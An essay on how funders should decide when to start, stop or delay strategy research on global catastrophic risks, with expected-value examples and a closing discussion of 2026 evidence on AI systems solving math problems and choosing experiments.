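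In a 2021 podcast interview, 80,000 Hours' *Ajeya Cotra on worldview diversification and how big the future could be*, Cotra said that people in established academic fields learn what counts as a publishable piece of work, while researchers on these broad questions have no such standard and nearly always find far more to do than they expected. She didn't regret most of the extra time, so she didn't think researchers should simply pick a number of hours and stick to it. But she also thought that some lines of inquiry take a lot of time and teach the researcher very little.

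*Tips for conducting worldview investigations* advises researchers to address the big question directly and try to reach a numerical answer, even one they can't properly justify and will revise later. It also recommends sharing rough drafts early. The reports it lists include one of about 90 pages and one of nearly 1,200, so the advice is probably harder to follow than it sounds.

An early rough answer shows how much accuracy the decision needs. Suppose a foundation will expand its AI programme if the chance of transformative AI within 20 years is above 10%. If a month's work gives an estimate of 40%, and the researcher can't think of any correction that would bring it below 10%, the foundation can go ahead. If the first estimate is 12%, another year of work could be well worth it.

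Cotra also described which disagreements are worth trying to resolve. Cotra, in *AMA*, a question-and-answer session on the EA Forum, distinguished these:

- One person knows more facts, for example about computer hardware. A solid investigation will often persuade the other to adopt the better number.
- One person has a more detailed model of something the other simplified. This is harder, but people will often accept a better model.
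- They give different weights to the same considerations. Progress is slow, usually takes long conversations, and an argument that persuades one person may not persuade the next.

Cotra thought that most large, lasting disagreements about AI came from different weights, and that people in effective altruism put too little effort into facts and models relative to weights. A researcher who has checked the facts and improved the model may therefore be at a good place to stop, even if readers still disagree. Cotra also expected lower returns from thinking longer about unknown unknowns, since it's often unclear which way they should move an estimate. One reader worried that this would lead researchers to study whatever is easiest. That danger is real and is a good reason to state the remaining uncertainty in the report, but it doesn't give researchers a way to reduce that uncertainty.

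Karnofsky had a more modest standard, which was that the team would publish recommendations once it had done substantial research and thought they were very likely better than what readers could find themselves. This is a good standard for strategy research, where researchers may never reach a complete answer and readers have to decide anyway.

### Signs that a project should end

The clearest sign that a project should stop is that no remaining result would change what anyone does. This can happen because the estimate is already far from the point where the decision would change, the budget meeting has passed, or the one official who cared has left. Weaker signs are that the researchers can't name the next step, that the last few months of work made the chapters longer without changing the conclusion, or that the same people could do something more valuable elsewhere.

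The last of these ended a strategy team at Coefficient Giving that worked on priorities among global catastrophic risks. David Bernard, who led the team for its final year before it closed in 2025, wrote that it "never really achieved product-market fit", because the grantmaking teams had more expertise and better contacts in their own areas. The organisation's leaders thought the team wasn't on track to answer their most important strategic questions and that its staff's time would be better spent on other work.

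This counts slightly against the idea that strategy research works best inside a large funder. The team had access to the people making the decisions and still couldn't answer their main questions. But by Bernard's account it spent much of its time on miscellaneous projects for other teams and on better ways to evaluate grants, so it wasn't a clean test of whether the questions were tractable. He also thought that a separate team worked better in global health, where researchers can study new literatures and build quantitative models. Ozzie, the EA Forum commenter who had asked about the closure, thought there were large projects on catastrophic risks that would need a team, and didn't know who else could do them.

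Closing a team is unpleasant, and people often put it off because of what they have already spent. Weitzman's stopping rule compares the best result so far with what the remaining searches could add, without counting past spending. Suppose a project has used its entire $200,000 and now has a 15% chance of producing an answer worth $500,000. Finishing it is worth up to 15% of $500,000, or $75,000. If it needs another $100,000, the funder should stop. If it needs another $60,000, the funder should pay, even though the project has been a bad investment overall. Refusing because the first $200,000 was wasted would also be a mistake, since that money is gone either way.

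When deciding whether to continue a project, a funder should ignore the money already spent but update its estimates of the remaining cost and the chance of success to reflect past work. That work may have produced data that makes the next step cheaper, or it may have failed in a way that makes success less likely.

Stopping a project is hard in strategy research because there is no clear sign of failure comparable to a failed drug trial. A report can run years late while its completion is always expected in another three months, and nobody can prove that more work won't produce a useful insight. The researcher also needs a finished report to get the next job, and the person who approved the grant doesn't want to explain an unfinished one.

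Suppose that every quarter the researcher asks for another $20,000 and estimates a 15% chance of success. Each request looks worth funding, since a 15% chance of a result worth $500,000 has an expected value of $75,000. After ten failures the funder has spent $200,000 and still can't be sure the estimate was wrong, because ten attempts that each had a 15% chance of success would all fail about 20% of the time.

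Funders can learn faster from promises the researcher expects to keep. If the researcher is 80% sure of finishing a model by June, 80% sure of getting comments from two named experts by September, and 80% sure of having a draft by December, the chance of missing all three is less than 1% if the outcomes are independent. The funder and the researcher can agree at the start that the project will end after two misses unless somebody outside it argues for continuing. They will find this much easier to agree on then than after most of the work is done.

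### Deciding whether to decide

Working out whether to run a pilot also takes time, so perhaps the funder should first work out whether that calculation is worth doing, and before that, whether to consider that question at all. In *On the regress problem of deciding how to decide*, Lin asks what could make it rational to stop this regress at some point, as everyone does.

Deliberation needn't add much to a project's cost. If each level of deliberation costs a tenth as much as what it evaluates, a $200,000 project needs a $20,000 pilot, $2,000 of thought about the pilot, $200 of thought about that, and so on. Even if this continued forever, the total would be about $222,000. In practice it ends after a few steps, when noticing the next level would take longer than the deliberation it calls for.

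Higher-level questions don't always take less effort to answer, though. Whether strategy research in general is worth funding is a harder question than whether to fund a particular project, and someone could spend a career on it. Even when a higher-level question does take less effort, that doesn't explain why stopping is philosophically justified. One reply is that people may stop once thinking further is no longer clearly better than acting. *Two paradoxes of bounded rationality* describes two broader approaches, which are to weaken the standards of rationality for people with limited time and ability, or to judge an action by whether the deliberation behind it was rational.

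A funder can set one rule for many cases instead of deciding afresh each time. GiveWell Labs, for example, planned to spend about 20 hours on a first look at each cause. At $75 an hour, each look cost about $1,500, and the team didn't have to calculate the ideal number of hours for each cause, such as asteroids. The team could still change the rule after trying it on enough causes, and by 2022 the time for a first look had increased to three weeks.

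Most choices about the order and size of investigations deserve even less thought than that. In the two-question example, choosing the right order was worth $4,000, or about 53 hours of a researcher's time. Picking the first question at random would have been better than spending two weeks on the choice, because two weeks of a researcher's time costs more than $4,000.

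## Should the research wait for more evidence or better tools?

A funder who has decided to investigate a question can still choose when to start. If better evidence or cheaper methods are on the way, the same money might buy a better answer in a few years, but that answer could come too late to use.

### Working early and working late

In a 2014 piece for the Global Priorities Project, the philosopher Toby Ord argued that the timing of work on existential risk could easily change its value tenfold. Someone who spends a decade making one kind of AI safer may learn that another risk was larger, that regulation mattered more, or that mainstream researchers would have done the same work anyway. Ord called this nearsightedness. People who start later know more about the danger and can use tools built in the meantime. He thought specific research done in 2014 might well have less than a tenth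 of the expected value of the same research done later.

Ord also gave reasons for doing some work early. A movement that trains specialists for the wrong risk wastes more effort each year until it changes course. People who acquire skills and political influence sooner can use them for longer. Money invested at a few percent buys about twice as much labour after two or three decades, but Ord thought an early hour spent recruiting could produce a hundred hours of work later. Finally, some research has many stages that must be done in order. He was least sure of this reason, because the business examples he knew of needed a head start of only a couple of years.

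Strategy research should be done early if it changes the direction of a lot of later work, and Ord described his own post as an attempt to do that. But strategy researchers are nearsighted too, and in 2014 nobody could know most of the facts needed to divide a budget among the risks of the 2040s. Ord's argument therefore supports early work on broad questions, such as whether to train specialists or generalists, much more than it supports early work on detailed plans.

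Ord's own schedule is a good example of nearsightedness. He used a survey in which the median expert gave roughly human-level AI a 50% chance of arriving by 2040, and concluded that most of the risk from AI was 25 to 35 years away. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), a study of how well AI systems choose experiments, reports that the AI Futures Project's model now has a median date of mid-2030 for superintelligence. If that is about right, anyone who put off technical work until the 2030s will have missed most of the time available for it. One commenter on Ord's post had suggested that AI might arrive in 10 years or in 50, and that early research would count for more if it arrived in 10.

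Ord allowed for some early technical research, mainly because it would show which risks were credible and help the field grow. Another commenter added that doing interesting research attracts people who want to do research, and that a group that only talks about it will attract talkers instead.

### Too little time to finish

Strategy research takes time to produce results, because researchers have to build models, look for crucial considerations and turn what they find into a plan. Rozendal and colleagues accepted that the sooner a catastrophe might come, the stronger the case for acting on our best current guess, but they were reluctant to act as if time were short. Hurried actions, such as raising the alarm without nuance, often seemed to them harmful in the long run, and many promising strategies need years to work.

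They expected slow strategies to be worth pursuing even after allowing for the chance that time runs out. Whether they are depends on how large that chance is. If a strategy needs ten years and has a 50% chance of getting them, it has to do twice as much good as a quick one to be equally attractive, and ten times as much if the chance is 10%. If the AI Futures Project's median date is right, a research programme that needs five years to influence anybody will probably finish too late.

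But nobody should rely on a single date. Ord argues in *Broad Timelines* that there isn't enough evidence to say when AI will transform the world, and that people should plan for the whole range of possibilities. A field can do this more easily than one person, because some researchers can prepare for 2029 while others prepare for 2045.

Other people's decisions can also set the deadline for research. Rozendal and colleagues worried that governments would adopt premature AI policies that would be hard to reverse and would rule out better strategies later. They preferred to persuade officials to wait. If that failed, they thought it might be right to step in and limit the damage, even if everyone would have been better off had nobody acted early.

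Suppose a parliament will vote in three months on an AI law that would be very hard to repeal. A three-year study would finish too late to inform the vote, but a three-week study that is right 65% of the time might help, because any accuracy above 60% had some value in the funder's original choice between programmes A and B.

### Learning by acting

While they wait, people can also learn by trying to change something and seeing what happens. But Rozendal and colleagues thought strategic uncertainty made this risky, because people who don't know which actions do harm may choose a harmful one.

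Rozendal concedes to Max that people can observe a government without much risk. This is quite a large concession, because it means that desk research isn't the only safe way to learn.

Suppose a group wants to know whether a health ministry would support stricter rules for dangerous laboratory work. Lobbying the minister would produce information worth $100,000, but has a 2% chance of causing a $10 million setback, an expected loss of $200,000. Interviewing five retired officials might produce 60% of the information with hardly any of the risk, so the group should interview them first. Even interviews carry some risk if the officials are still in office, because they would learn what the group is worried about from its questions about engineered pandemics.

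Rozendal and colleagues suggested a similar compromise for AI policy. People could work on near- and medium-term policies, from which they would learn somewhat less than from ambitious long-term ones, but with much less risk of lasting harm.

Max also expected useful work on strategy to look more like executives debating their company's plans than like Newton discovering mechanics, and was reluctant to call it research. Rozendal answered that good company strategies draw on a lot of research by employees and consultants, and that companies can judge how they are doing by their profits. Rozendal is right about profits, but the lack of a similar measure outside business also makes it harder to learn by acting. A group that lobbies for safer laboratories may never find out whether it prevented a pandemic, though it can still learn smaller things, such as which officials reply to letters.

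### Could AI do the work later?

The newest reason to wait is that AI might soon do strategy research cheaply. 80,000 Hours accepts that macrostrategy may become easier, because researchers will know more about how AI is developing and may have very sophisticated AI tools for the hardest reasoning. But it thinks it unwise to rely on this happening soon, because an AI system that is excellent at one task can be poor at another. Because nobody knows which risks will become urgent first, it also recommends that some people look far ahead while others work on dangers that are already apparent.

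Forethought's argument for preparing early is also a reason not to delay the research, because anyone who accepts it needs at least a rough idea now of what to prepare for.

I think the case for waiting is stronger than it was a year ago, but it's much stronger for some kinds of research than for others. Mathematics is the clearest example of what can change.

### Four thousand problems at once

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased AI model that it had given about 4,000 open mathematics problems. The manuscripts contain solutions or progress on 372 of them. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the model fully solved 63% of the 372 and solved special cases of another 27%. That makes about 234 full solutions, or 6% of the problems it was given.

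*OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single AI agent. Leech and colleagues estimate that each result took about three hours of computing on average, which they very roughly price at $100 to $1,000. The most famous result, a partial version of the Riemann hypothesis, probably took far more. If failed attempts cost the same as successful ones, trying all 4,000 problems cost between $400,000 and $4 million, or about $1,700 to $17,000 per full solution.

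At the lower price, an attempt costs the same as 80 minutes of a researcher's time at $75 an hour. It would make no sense to pay a mathematician to spend a day predicting whether the model could solve a problem, because letting the model try would cost less. Giving each problem a month of a human researcher's time would have cost $50 million, so choosing the right problems would have been very important. When attempts are cheap enough, a funder doesn't need to predict which ones will succeed.

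A 94% failure rate is tolerable only because mathematicians can separate the successes from the failures. Leech and colleagues found that 42% of the results came with a complete proof that a computer can check. People can also find mistakes in the others. OpenAI removed three papers because a sign error invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two depended on (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026).

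Suppose an AI system writes reports on 4,000 strategic questions at $1,000 each. All the reports are fluent, but only 10% are right. No computer can check them, so a human expert spends a week reading each one and judges it correctly 80% of the time. The experts will accept 320 reports that are right and 720 that are wrong, so more than two-thirds of the accepted reports will be wrong. The reading will cost $12 million, three times as much as the writing. Having three experts judge each report independently and decide by majority vote would cost $36 million, and about half of the accepted reports would still be wrong.

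Some parts of strategy research are much closer to mathematics. A person can check an AI system's list of what governments spend on pandemic prevention, or rerun its calculations. A search for crucial considerations may also benefit from many quick attempts. If a system produces 500 objections to a plan, a reader may be able to discard most of them within a minute each and notice the one that matters. Bostrom's argument that somebody will develop nanotechnology anyway is easy to understand once someone has thought of it. But weighing it against all the other considerations is hard, and gets harder as the list grows.

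### Can AI systems choose what to study?

A researcher can't try everything when each attempt takes a lot of resources, so they also need judgement about what to try. Jaffe and Sherburn tested one part of this judgement, which is choosing experiments once someone has set the problem. They wrote eight open-ended AI research tasks, such as selecting training data for a language model. The system or person being tested described each experiment in words, and the same separate AI agent always wrote the code and reported the results, so good programmers had no advantage.

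At least two of 24 human experts tried each task, and Jaffe and Sherburn compared the AI systems with the best of them. The best system, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts, meaning it needed less than half the computing time to reach the same score. Each of its attempts cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for a human expert's, so a funder could buy 32 of its attempts for the price of one expert's and keep the best.

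Jaffe and Sherburn designed the tasks to be easy to check. Scoring usually took less than ten minutes, and the researcher could see a score after each experiment. The efficiency of two AI systems fell by half or slightly more on versions of four tasks that hid the scoring method. With only four tasks, this drop could be chance, and the experts didn't try these versions, so it's unclear whether they would have done better than the AI systems. This is still the most relevant part of the study for strategy researchers, because they never get a score.

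The experts were also better at telling a real improvement from a lucky result. The strongest ones first measured how much the score varied between identical runs, and later ignored any gain smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1, another strong system, rarely repeated an experiment. None of the 540 AI submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified used a truly new method, but neither did any of the human submissions.

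Choosing the problem is a different skill. In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave six language models the research literature in four areas of computing up to the end of 2025 and had them write more than 90,000 research proposals. They then compared the proposals with the papers that people published in 2026. The ideas in the proposals matched the human papers only 18% as well as the human papers matched one another. The models found the same problems as the human papers fairly often, but they came up with the same methods and research plans much less often.

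Zhong and colleagues asked experts to judge proposals and human papers without knowing which were which. The proposals that matched no human paper did worst, which suggests that they were generally not good ideas that others had missed. The models tested include small, cheap ones such as Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, so the strongest systems may do much better.

The experts found the AI proposals closest to the human papers in presentation and furthest behind in chance of success. This would be a bad combination in strategy research, where readers often have little to judge a report by except how convincing it sounds. Funders can't yet leave the checking to another AI system either. Zhong and colleagues cite studies in which AI judges rated unsound ideas as sound and disagreed with experts about which ideas were new.

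This could change quickly. In Jaffe and Sherburn's tests, the efficiency of the best systems has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. The quality of their final results has doubled only about every 15 months. A funder who decides today that AI can't do a piece of strategy research should probably test that again within six months.

### Which questions should come first?

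Research done today is less valuable if a better tool is coming, but how much less depends on when the decisions have to be made. Suppose the funder has to choose between programmes A and B every year for ten years, with $10 million each time, and won't learn from the grants whether B works. The study that is right 80% of the time is worth $2.5 million for each year's grant, or $25 million over ten years, leaving aside the chance that it reaches no answer or that the funder ignores it.

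Now suppose that in three years an AI system will be able to do the same study for almost nothing and be right 90% of the time. The funder should then follow the new study whenever the two disagree, so the old one becomes useless. Today's study is therefore worth only what it adds to the first three grants:

| When the AI study becomes available | Value of doing today's study |
|---|---|
| After one year | $2.5 million |
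| After three years | $7.5 million |
| After ten years or never | $25 million |

The funder doesn't know which row is right. If there is a 60% chance that the AI study comes after three years and a 40% chance that it doesn't come within ten, today's study is worth $14.5 million, still a lot more than most studies cost. The prospect of better tools reduces the value of slow projects the most. If today's study takes two years to finish and the AI study comes after three, today's study can improve only one grant before then, which makes it worth $2.5 million.

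So the questions to study now are those that inform choices people must make before better tools arrive. A law that parliament will vote on this year is a clear example. Another is whether a field should train more specialists or more generalists, because organisations already make that choice whenever they hire, and it will take years to reverse. For an annual budget, it is probably best to do a quick, rough study now and a better one later.

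Some evidence also has to be collected now or it will be lost. An AI system in 2030 won't be able to go back and ask officials what they believe in 2026, or record people's forecasts of events that have already happened. Interviews and forecasts are fairly inexpensive to collect, and better tools would make them more valuable.

Before funders rely on AI for strategy, they also need to know how to judge its advice. They could borrow the method of *IdeaTaste* and give a system only the information available at some past date, then ask it which laws would pass or which programmes would meet their targets. They would have to make sure the system hadn't already learned the answers in training. Bad results would be a strong reason not to trust the system with harder questions, though good results wouldn't prove that it could predict effects a century away.

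Research on most other questions can wait. If nobody will act on a long review of existing studies before 2030, there is little reason to spend two years writing it now. The same seems true of research on how to share out resources if civilisation expands into space, one of the neglected topics that 80,000 Hours lists.

But that decision could also come sooner, because AI good enough to do strategy research would probably also speed up engineering and science. A choice that looks fifty years away might then come within a few years. The people making it would need time to read the AI's advice, argue about it and agree on what to do, and AI may not speed that up much. A few months of work now on the options for space and who would have to agree to them seems a reasonable precaution.
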